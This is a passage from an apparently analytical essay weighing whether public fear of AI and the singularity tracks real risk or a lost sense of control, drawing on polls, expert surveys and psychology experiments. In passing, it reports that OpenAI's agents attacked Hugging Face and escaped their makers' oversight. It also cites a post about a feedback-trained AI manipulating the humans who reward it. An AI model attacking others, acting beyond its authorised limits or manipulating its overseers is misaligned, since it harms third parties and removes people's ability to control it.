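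Chapman University's annual survey of American fears covers a much wider range of dangers. In April 2026 it asked 1,221 adults how afraid they were of each. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, says that AI has entered the top ten for the first time. Its harm to politics ranked third, with 51.9 per cent afraid or very afraid, and its harm to the economy seventh. Corrupt officials (61.1 per cent) and a new world war (58 per cent) ranked first and second. However, this was also the first year in which the researchers asked specifically about AI in this way, so the new entries are not evidence that fear of AI has risen. The ranking also needs some care, because slightly more people said they feared AI's effect on politics than the serious illness of someone they love (51.8 per cent), yet most of them would probably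 fear the illness more if they actually faced it.

Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. ABC News, which didn't offer one, found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it was good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39 per cent said that AI does more harm than good, because 52 per cent said it does equal amounts of both. Someone comparing the 57 and 39 per cent figures could mistake the effect of the missing option for an 18-point rise in hostility to AI.

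### Whether fear rose with the evidence

If the risk explanation is right, fear should grow when signs of danger appear, as many did in the summer of 2026. Testing this requires asking similar samples the same question before and after those signs appeared. Several pollsters did this, though they mostly asked about AI in general.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
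| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Will AI's impact on the US be negative over ten years? (Annenberg) | 41.9% in February–March 2026 | 39.5% in June–July 2026 |
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI in daily life? (Pew) | 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |

Only Quinnipiac's comparison spans the attack on Hugging Face and everything that followed, and it shows no rise. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March sample of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The September margin was 3.5 points. Because the two samples were separate, the margin on the change is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points. The two-point fall is well within that margin. The true change probably lies between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, so the events of the summer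 did not make a large difference to this answer.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports the Reuters/Ipsos figures. The 39 per cent share is the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 people, chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a change of nearly four points or more. The August poll also came after the attack, so comparing the two months covers the September warnings but not the attack.

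The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best design, because the researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice. However, the second round ended on 19 July, just too early to cover the events. Hugging Face had announced a security incident three days earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whose agents were responsible. Pew Research Center (2026) finished its June survey of 3,488 adults before the attack began.

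These two surveys are still useful as a baseline. Annenberg's respondents became no gloomier about AI's effect on the country between spring and summer. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, far more than chance would explain. So people can change their minds about AI quickly, at least on local matters. In the March poll that Birnbaum describes, opponents of local data centres mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. A data centre is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that neighbours can hope to stop, and people's opinions may change most where they have some effective control. The survey cannot show whether this explains the rise.

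The larger changes in general opinion came earlier. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. In Gallup's yearly survey, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. AI systems became more capable throughout those years, so fear has not simply followed capability. People may have taken two years without a disaster as a sign of safety, which would be a fairly sensible inference. Or the alarm of 2023, when chatbots were new and prominent researchers first warned of extinction, may have worn off with time.

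Young adults' views changed most. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, Gallup's figure rose from 36 to 47 per cent in the last year, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent. They do seem to be responding to circumstances, but more to the job market than to the prospect of runaway machines.

The main weakness of this evidence is that none of these questions mentions loss of control. Someone who read about OpenAI's agents in August might have become much more worried about losing control of AI without changing their view of what it does for their daily life. Comparing different pollsters' questions does not solve the problem. In February, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64 per cent.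 These similar figures do not show that opinion was unchanged, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose one of its three answers. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent for "too fast" in early May, well before the summer.

The extinction question has the opposite problem, because 76 per cent of voters already agreed in 2023 that AI could threaten the human race, which left little room for the figure to rise. It is therefore a poor measure of how people reacted when an AI agent later first broke into another company.

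Even a clear rise would have several possible causes. Between late August and the third week of September, OpenAI published its account of the attack, an Anthropic researcher resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for a slowdown. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about the slowdown. The attack is evidence about the machines themselves, while warnings from people who know the machines are second-hand evidence, only as reliable as the people who give them. Weeks of constant coverage can also raise fear without adding any evidence, because people judge a danger more likely when examples come to mind easily.

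Asking people what they had heard about AI would help, but less than it seems. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of frequent users of AI expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. Gazzetta reports a smaller gap of the same kind for fear of AI's effect on politics. Experience may calm people by showing them how limited the systems are, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. People who follow the news about AI will differ from others in similar ways.

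### How far experts disagree

If the public is picking up signs of a real danger, specialists should see them too, and some do. In September Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Surveys show that this view is unusual among specialists.

In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to such work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, and 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. It is easy to agree that something is "plausible", and with 103 people each figure may be off by almost ten points even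 if they were a random sample of researchers. They probably weren't, because people with strong views are more likely to answer.

Twenty-six per cent of the researchers thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, while 35 per cent expected this to take between three and 25 years. Almost half (48.5 per cent) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Like the American public, most of them saw greater danger in what people might do with AI than in the machines themselves.

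In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran a much larger survey, asking 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term future. Among those who gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median was 5 per cent. The average was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

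Wording also affects experts' answers. AI Impacts asked another group of the same researchers a narrower question, about the chance of extinction or disempowerment resulting from people being unable to control advanced AI systems. The median was 10 per cent, double the median for the broader question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher was inconsistent. But if naming the mechanism can change specialists' answers this much, the public's 73 and 27 per cent look less surprising.

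The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Specialists may give higher estimates because they understand the technology better, or because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

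The institute then tested whether discussion would close the gap. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The groups understood each other's arguments much better by the end, but the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

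This suggests that asking experts is unlikely to settle the matter. Informed people who had weeks to study the arguments hardly changed their views, and it is implausible that they were all responding to a feeling of powerlessness. A belief that resists new arguments may rest on a broader view of how the world usually works. Some people compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, while others compare it to the many technologies that took decades to change anything. So under the evidence test, an ordinary person's fear that doesn't change with the news only weakly supports the control explanation.

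### What agreement with experts would show

The typical expert sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad, which is good reason to be concerned, as the 73 per cent are. The 27 per cent of voters who think extinction likely are far more pessimistic than that, and the 17 per cent who call the destruction of humanity almost certain are more pessimistic still. The public is also much gloomier than the experts about the general effects of AI. In a 2024 survey by Pew, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but most of them also earn their living from it.

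Where the two groups agree, they have not reached the same conclusion independently, because the public learned much of what it knows about runaway AI from people in the industry. The Express Tribune reports that about half of Americans think AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent think the warnings are marketing to make the products look more powerful. When many people pick up a fear from these warnings, or from the same film, their fears are not separate evidence for the danger.

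Such agreement would still fit the risk explanation of people's fear, since it is reasonable to take seriously a warning from someone who builds the machines and often speaks against their own commercial interest.

Polls also show that many people want more control over AI, but this wish cannot explain why the public fears AI more than experts do. Slashdot's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* quotes a 2025 Pew survey in which a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In an earlier Pew survey, 55 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of AI experts wanted more control, yet 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. A lack of control might explain the difference, since 59 per cent of the public thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their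 lives, compared with 46 per cent of the experts.

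## Whether people who feel less control fear AI more

Comparing the public with experts cannot show whether a lack of control makes people afraid, because the two groups differ in other ways too. A fairer test is to measure control and fear in the same people and see whether those who feel less control are more afraid.

### What a study would have to find

The control explanation holds only if people who feel less in control fear AI more, and by enough to explain more than a small part of the fear. To test this, researchers need to measure a sense of control that has nothing to do with AI, as in the source test. They should also measure fear of runaway machines rather than fear of, say, losing a job.

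The link between feeling less control and fearing AI should also hold among people who consider AI equally dangerous. Otherwise, feeling powerless may just reflect how dangerous someone believes AI is. The link should be stronger for fear of AI than for fear of dogs or flying, since people who feel helpless may be more anxious about everything.

No study so far meets all these conditions. Most report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link and 1 means two things rise and fall together perfectly.

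### A general sense of control

Psychologists often measure locus of control, the degree to which a person believes that outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on outside forces (external). In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) compared it with fear of AI in 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults from Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. The participants answered in July 2023 and shared the survey link with one another online. Their average age was 21, and three-quarters were women.

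Two questions, including "If I work hard, I will succeed", measured internal control, and two, including "Fate often gets in the way of my plans", measured external control. Four more measured how afraid people were of things such as robots that make their own decisions.

Fear had a correlation of 0.11 with external control and 0.04 with internal control. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.11 means about 53 or 54 per cent of the people in the top half for external control are also in the top half for fear. With no link, it would be 50 per cent.

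The correlation may be weak partly because the questions were unreliable. Answers to the two questions on external control agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for the fear scale. The usual correction for this divides the correlation by √(0.45 × 0.77), which raises it from 0.11 to about 0.19, still a small correlation.

Intolerance of uncertainty, or difficulty coping with not knowing what will happen, was more strongly correlated with fear of AI than locus of control was. Its two parts are prospective anxiety, which is worrying ahead and trying to prepare, and inhibitory anxiety, which is freezing when things are unclear. Their correlations with fear of AI were 0.24 and 0.20, respectively. After adjusting for country, gender and whether people lived in a town, Kerbage and colleagues found no significant direct link between locus of control and fear, only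 indirect links through these two kinds of anxiety.

To estimate an indirect link, researchers multiply how much anxiety changes with locus of control by how much fear changes with anxiety. People who believed that outside forces run their lives froze more, which went with slightly more fear (0.02). People who believed that they run their own lives froze less, which went with slightly less fear (−0.01), but they also worried ahead more, which went with more fear (0.05). The largest of the three indirect links therefore goes against the control explanation, because it connects a stronger sense of control with more fear. Kerbage and colleagues suggest that such people keep gathering information about AI until it overwhelms them. It may also be that people who expect to control their own lives have more to lose from something they cannot control, but the study tested neither idea.

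The direct link from external control narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069), but its estimate, 0.07, was more than three times the indirect one. The study is therefore better evidence that the overall link is small than that it runs only through uncertainty.

People who believe in fate also might not be especially afraid. Kerbage and colleagues cite research in Muslim populations that links this belief to inner serenity as well as to a more external locus of control. The control explanation requires people to feel that they lack control and to want it, but a question about fate measures only whether they feel they lack it. Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published a scale for the desire for control in 1979, but Kerbage and colleagues did not use such a scale.

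*Attitude towards AI* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer pattern in British and Arab samples. An external locus of control went with more fear of AI, and an internal one with more acceptance. People were also more afraid if they thought explanations of an AI system's decisions were hard to get. This is a belief about AI, so it fits the view that the fear is a response to risk, though getting an explanation may also make people feel more in control.

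*On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) again links internal control with acceptance, but reports that personality mattered less than expected. Acceptance also doesn't rule out fear. Kerbage and colleagues note that people can be afraid of self-driving cars and still decide to use them.

If people who feel in control are calmer about AI, they may be overlooking its dangers. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* examines internal locus of control and an overly rosy view of AI that neglects its dangers in an international sample of 543 people. But the measure of this rosy view overlapped strongly with simple questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI, so it is hard to tell people who ignore the dangers from people who have thought about them and are not convinced.

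### Control over AI itself

A person may feel in charge of their life in general and still feel helpless about AI. In early 2026, Liang and Du asked 548 humanities and social science students in China to rate statements about this helplessness, such as "Many AI-related changes affecting my learning and future career are beyond my control" (*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, 2026). The students also rated how much they felt AI threatened them, for example by reducing their chances of employment.

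Students who felt more control saw less threat. The link was moderate on its own, at roughly 0.33 in size after allowing for measurement error. It shrank to −0.135 when Liang and Du took account of workload, experience with AI and several other factors. Adding perceived control to their model raised the share of differences in perceived threat that it explained from 41.9 to 42.9 per cent. Whether students thought the effort of adapting to AI would pay off mattered much more.

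The strongest predictor was having too much to do. Overloaded students have less time to learn new skills, so AI may really be a greater threat to their careers. The finding therefore doesn't clearly support the control explanation, even though a heavy workload is a fact about the student and not about the machines. A student can also expect AI to spoil the job market without expecting it to escape human control.

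*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) tested reactions to a machine instead of an idea. In a laboratory, 125 participants met a virtual-reality character that they took to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Situational control and attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened participants felt, and those who felt more threatened also disliked the system more. The effect of attitudes to human uniqueness resembles the wounded pride that Turing described. It offers an alternative to the control explanation, since people can resent a clever machine even when they are free to end the encounter.

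*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to supporting the popular story. In the first of its four studies, 300 Americans rated ten conspiracy beliefs about AI. Five were about people plotting with AI, such as governments that use it to monitor everyone, and the other five were about AI itself plotting, by collecting information "in order to monitor and control humanity". People who believed one kind mostly believed the other.

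People who thought AI was more autonomous believed more strongly in such plots (0.32), but how intelligent they thought it was made no clear difference (0.09). The pattern is fairly sensible, because the ability to act without people might put a machine beyond control, while intelligence alone does not.

Zhao and colleagues then tested which feelings linked autonomy to conspiracy beliefs. The indirect link through a sense that AI threatens society was 0.107. The link through a lack of control was 0.031 and barely significant, and the link through powerlessness was not significant. People seem to suspect autonomous machines because they think the machines are dangerous, and much less because they feel helpless.

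But the choice of questions favoured this result. Conspiracy beliefs and the threat questions were both about society, whereas the control questions asked whether AI had made the person's own work, free time or family life uncontrollable. Few people felt that it had, and the average answer was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The feelings were also so closely correlated that no calculation can reliably separate their contributions.

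Believing in a conspiracy is also different from being afraid. Someone may be sure that the government uses AI to watch people and not care, while someone else may fear runaway machines without suspecting a plot. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face though nobody at OpenAI had plotted it. The two attitudes do overlap. In a study of 298 people, Stein et al. (2024) found that those prone to conspiracy beliefs viewed AI more negatively.

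### Fear scales that already mention control

Very few researchers have measured fear of the singularity by name. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking 159 Americans to rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.38, slightly on the fearful side. People who were more afraid expected worse consequences from the singularity (0.51) and had a less favourable attitude to AI (−0.30). How much they used AI made no clear difference to their fear.

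Coelho and colleagues did not measure sense of control, so their study cannot test the control explanation. Adding such a measure would not be enough, because one of the study's seven statements itself mentions loss of control: "I am concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable."

Suppose one woman agrees with this statement because she has read about the attack on Hugging Face and thinks a more capable system could do lasting harm. Another agrees because she hates depending on anything she cannot direct, including her satnav. They get the same score, although the risk explanation fits the first woman and the control explanation fits the second. If a researcher then asked both whether AI feels beyond their control, both would probably say yes, and the researcher would find a link between lack of control and fear partly because the two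 questions ask about the same thing. The statement also combines two claims, so someone who expects machines to surpass people but remain under control has no good way to answer.

Common measures of anxiety about AI tend to combine three things that would be easy to ask about separately: how likely AI is to escape control, how bad that would be, and how much the person minds not being in charge. One well-known scale has a part called "sociotechnical blindness", which *Born to Fear the Machine?* explains as fear of losing control over AI, including behaviour that escapes human oversight. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* describes it as a set of misconceptions, among them the belief that AI may operate independently of human oversight. After July 2026 that belief is hard to call a misconception, but a well-informed person who holds it would still score higher.

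*Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* defines AI anxiety in general as unease associated with a perceived loss of control over AI. That definition makes the control explanation nearly true regardless of how people answer. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, also classifies worries about privacy and discriminatory decisions as "loss-of-control anxiety". But someone who worries that a biased program will refuse them a mortgage is mainly worried about not getting the mortgage, rather than about lacking control over AI.

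The same thing happens when researchers sort what people write. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to classify posts from two Reddit communities about the harms of AI. They put posts about existential risk under the heading "Autonomy and Sense of Control". One such post is about an AI system that receives its reward through human feedback and might learn to change the humans. It describes a specific mechanism, so it does well on the account test. Zhu and colleagues report that fear was concentrated in concerns about autonomy, control and technical risk. Because they counted existential risk as a concern about control, this does not show that a lost sense of control caused the fear.

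The wording of the questions affects the size of the correlations. Zhao and colleagues' questions about threat come close to measuring fear, since one is about whether people are "often scared that something is going to happen to me" because of AI.

| Measure of control | Does it mention AI? | Measure of fear or threat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control (Kerbage and colleagues) | No | Fear of robots and AI | 0.04 |
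| External locus of control (Kerbage and colleagues) | No | Fear of robots and AI | 0.11 |
| Lack of control (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | AI as a threat to society | 0.55 |
| Powerlessness (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | AI as a threat to society | 0.66 |
| Powerlessness (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | AI as a threat to oneself | 0.73 |

The samples and scales differ, so the comparison is rough. Some of the increase may be real, since people may well fear AI because they feel helpless about AI in particular. But anyone who is upset about AI for any reason can give high answers to all of Zhao and colleagues' questions, and this alone would produce large correlations. The strong links found with measures that mention AI are therefore harder to interpret than the weak links found with general measures.

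### Beliefs about the end of the world

Fear of the singularity may also be part of a wider expectation of disaster. Matthew Billet and three other psychologists surveyed 1,409 American adults from six religious and nonreligious groups about the end of the world. Nearly one in three expected it within their lifetime (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

Billet's team measured how soon people thought the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, and whether it would be good or bad. They also measured personal control, which UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes as how much influence a person has over the outcome. Each participant then judged one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random, so only about 280 people would have judged technological risks, the kind that included unregulated AI.

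People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Petrova does not list personal control among the beliefs that predicted this view. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime fear climate change, pandemics and AI more than others do, and want costly action to stop them.

If the same people fear all these things, their fear of AI probably comes partly from their general outlook, not only from what AI systems do. That somewhat weakens the risk explanation, but it supports the control explanation only if the outlook comes from feeling powerless. Support for martial law, one of the extreme measures in the survey, could express a wish for control or just a belief that the danger justifies it. The fears may also shape the outlook, since someone who has looked into pandemics, climate change and AI and found each alarming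 has some reason to expect the end sooner.

### What causes what

A correlation between feeling less control and fearing AI more doesn't by itself show what causes it. Powerlessness may make people afraid, as the control explanation claims, or fear may make people feel powerless, since a frightened person tends to notice what they cannot do. A correct view of the danger may also produce both, because anyone who learns that a leading company lost track of its own agents has reason both to worry and to feel they have little say.

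A made-up example shows how misleading this last case could be. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people have read about the attack on Hugging Face. Of these readers, 80 per cent are afraid and 80 per cent feel powerless, but neither feeling affects the other. Among the other 50 people, both figures are 20 per cent.

| | Feel powerless | Do not feel powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who are afraid | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
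| Non-readers who are afraid | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Everyone who is afraid | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In a survey of these 100 people, those who feel powerless would be more than twice as likely to be afraid as those who don't, even though feeling powerless causes none of their fear. If we compare only readers, the link disappears, because 80 per cent of them are afraid in both groups.

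Researchers could try the same thing by comparing people who see the same amount of danger, but this might hide a real effect. If powerlessness makes people see more danger, and seeing danger makes them afraid, then the control explanation is right, but the link between powerlessness and fear would vanish in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues' figures have this problem. Zhao and colleagues treat threat and lack of control as separate routes to suspicion, but feeling helpless could be part of what makes AI seem threatening.

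Their questions are also about feeling powerless "because of AI", which makes AI the cause. The control explanation requires that people felt powerless before they feared AI. Locus of control is a better measure here, since a fear of robots is unlikely to make a 21-year-old believe in fate. An anxious temperament could still produce both the fear and the belief, and Kerbage and colleagues did not ask about unrelated fears, which might have revealed such a temperament.

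All these researchers measured control and fear at about the same time. Interviewing the same people twice would help show whether feeling powerless makes people fear AI, especially if some of them had lost control over something unrelated to AI in between, through an illness or an eviction. If their fear of AI rose more than that of people who had read the same news but had no such loss, powerlessness would be the more likely cause.

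## What happens when experimenters change control or information

Surveys that compare people who feel powerless with people who don't cannot show what causes any difference between them. Experiments give better evidence because researchers assign people to groups at random and change one thing for one group. A difference that appears afterwards probably comes from that change. Researchers have varied how they describe a machine to people, how much control people feel they have, and what people read about the dangers of AI. Nearly all these experiments measured opinions within a single session, so the results are first reactions and may not last.

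### Changing the machine

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research.

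In the source test, the risk explanation predicts this result because a robot that can ignore orders is harder to stop. The control explanation also predicts it, because such a robot leaves people feeling less in control. Both kinds of threat helped explain the negative attitudes, though the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often stronger. That counts mainly against the idea that people fear clever machines out of wounded pride.

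The robots in the video also differed both in whether they acted without instructions and in whether they refused instructions. The experiment can't show which difference bothered people.

After their survey linked conspiracy beliefs about AI to how autonomous people thought it was, Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Some read that ShopWise needed instructions from users, and others read that it did not. ShopWise also served the users' interests in some descriptions and the app developers' interests in others. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including one that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information "in order to control society". They also rated how much technology like ShopWise threatens society.

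The second experiment, also with 400 Americans, replaced ShopWise with ChatBanker, an AI that talks to a bank's customers. The third used a revised ShopWise with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China. The table shows the differences between group averages, in points on the seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Autonomous AI: conspiracy beliefs | Autonomous AI: threat to society | AI serving the company: conspiracy beliefs | AI serving the company: threat to society |
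|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, US | +0.91 | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.34 |
| ChatBanker, US | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| ShopWise, US and China | +0.70 | +0.48 | +0.75 | +0.97 |

Chance could explain the two smallest differences in threat (0.21 and 0.34), but not the differences in conspiracy beliefs. The largest difference, 0.91, is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about the autonomous ShopWise would hold the stronger conspiracy beliefs about two times in three. Even so, that group's average was only 3.74, below the middle of the scale, so the description made people less sure that ShopWise was innocent without convincing the average reader of a plot.

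Autonomy mattered less for ChatBanker, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the different setting may explain some of the inconsistencies between the first two experiments. A simpler reason is that the description raised people's ratings of ChatBanker's autonomy by only about half a point, compared with 1.4 points for ShopWise.

The results on interests better distinguish the two explanations. In the second and third experiments, changing whose interests the AI served did not clearly change how autonomous people thought it was, but it raised the perceived threat by 0.55 and 0.97 points. A customer gives as many instructions to a chatbot that serves the bank as to one that serves the customer, but has less reason to trust the bank's chatbot. People therefore seem to respond to what a machine is for, as expected under the risk explanation, and not only to how independent it is.

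However, participants don't seem to have considered the AI's autonomy and whose interests it served together. In Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments, autonomy is dangerous mainly when a machine's aims conflict with people's. If participants had reasoned this way, autonomy should have raised their suspicions most when the AI served the company. In the first two experiments, the two effects on conspiracy beliefs added up, although with about 100 people in each of the four groups, a modest interaction could have gone unnoticed. In the third, the pattern differed between the two countries.

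Americans held stronger conspiracy beliefs than the Chinese participants did. But whose interests ShopWise served explained about 14 per cent of the variation in these beliefs in China, compared with 1 per cent in the United States. Zhao and colleagues had expected autonomy to matter more to Americans, because of their concerns about privacy, but found no clear sign that it did. The Chinese participants also accepted the description of ShopWise's interests more readily, so the two groups may have had somewhat different ideas of the machine they were judging.

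Feeling threatened by a shopping app is different from fearing a superintelligence. An app can annoy people or misuse their data, but few would expect it to end human civilisation. The experiments also did not measure whether an autonomous ShopWise made people feel less in control, so they don't show whether people found it threatening because it could do more harm or because it could act without them.

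*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people felt less in control when government officials used AI than when officials did the same kind of work alone. The standardised effect was 0.25, and the result held in every area of government in the study. Here the use of AI led to the loss of control, whereas the control explanation requires the loss of control to come first. The feeling may also be accurate, since citizens may find it harder to argue with a program than with an official.

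### Changing the person's sense of control

A direct test of the control explanation would vary people's sense of control while keeping the AI the same. Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on other beliefs, mostly to test the theory of compensatory control. According to this theory, people dislike seeing the world as random, so when they have little control over their own lives, they compensate by believing more strongly in something that keeps the world in order, such as a powerful God or a competent government.

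In a 2008 experiment, Aaron Kay and four colleagues asked people to describe a recent pleasant event. Some had to choose an event they had total control over, and others one they had no control over. All the events had to be pleasant so that a bad mood would not explain the result. Those who remembered having no control then believed more strongly in a God who controls events. The difference disappeared when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller, which suggested that people wanted a God in control and not just the comfort of religion.

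Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see patterns that weren't there, such as images in visual noise and false connections in stock market information. They were also more likely to suspect conspiracies and develop superstitions. The effect shrank when participants could affirm their sense of who they were.

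Compensatory control theory makes no obvious prediction about fear of the singularity. A conspiracy may be grimly comforting because it means somebody is in charge. A machine that nobody can predict or direct doesn't offer that comfort, and the singularity is by definition the point at which prediction fails. Someone who needs the world to seem orderly might well reject the idea of a singularity. The theory fits people who suspect a secret plan behind AI better than people who think nobody has a plan.

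The experiments have also had problems. Kay's study had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that a study of that size had at best a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggested. They repeated the crucial part with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Kay was a co-author, and the team agreed on the analysis with reviewers before collecting data.

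On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in a controlling God averaged 2.55 among Dutch participants who remembered having no control and 2.76 among those who remembered having it, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the United States, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20, a difference in the predicted direction but well within what chance would produce. Hoogeveen and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about five times more likely in the Netherlands, and eleven times more likely in the United States, if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

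The task had also failed at an earlier step. Participants had followed the instructions, since those in the no-control group reported much less control over the event they recalled. But remembering the event did not change how much control they felt over their lives in general. Some of the answers help explain why. One American in the no-control group described a dinner at which a neighbour quietly paid the bill, which he found thoughtful. A memory like that seems unlikely to make anyone need God to restore order.

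This weakens the replication as a test of the theory, because it can't show what people believe when their sense of control falls. But it still casts doubt on the earlier experiments that relied on similar tasks. Kay's team had checked their task only in a separate pilot study, reasoning that people who had already turned to God would no longer report a lack of control. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that this can't explain their own result, since their participants had not turned to God either.

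Van Elk and Lodder (2018) had earlier reported a similar result in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*. In seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect agents, they found no overall effect of threatening people's sense of control. They then reanalysed an earlier summary of 55 studies, which had reported an average correlation of 0.24 between such threats and beliefs that give the world structure. They found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Correcting for it reduced the correlation to about 0.19.

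Some link between control and belief also appears when researchers measure people's sense of control rather than manipulate it. Among Hoogeveen's American participants, those who felt less control over their lives believed somewhat more strongly in a controlling God, but the Dutch participants showed no such link. In four of their seven experiments, Van Elk and Lodder found that people's general sense of control was correlated with some of the beliefs they measured. But the influence could run the other way, since a person who believes that God decides everything has a good reason to say that they are not in charge of their life.

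### When less control means more optimism

One set of experiments in this tradition is more closely related to technology, and its results point away from fear. Rutjens's *Start making sense* (2012) describes four studies that he and two colleagues had published in *Yes we can* (2010). They argued that people who aren't religious might find comfort in the idea that human progress will eventually bring things under control.

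In the first study, students recalled an event they either could or could not control, then read a short essay arguing that progress is an illusion. The 36 who completed the questionnaire rated the essay's author from 1 to 9. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave an average of 4.42, compared with 5.63 in the other group, so they seemed to resent the attack on progress more.

To test whether they had simply been in a mood to resent anything, the second study had 155 participants read either the same essay or an equally critical one about the Dutch railways. Each participant first gave three reasons why the future is controllable or three reasons why it is uncontrollable. Thinking about an uncontrollable future lowered the rating of the author who attacked progress from 5.01 to 4.06, but did not clearly change the rating of the one who attacked the railways (4.71 and 4.61).

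The third study compared 25 student passengers on an aeroplane with 18 students on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress (4.13 versus 3.41 out of 7). However, the experimenters had not assigned them to fly, and the passengers may have been more cheerful about the future for reasons other than feeling less in control.

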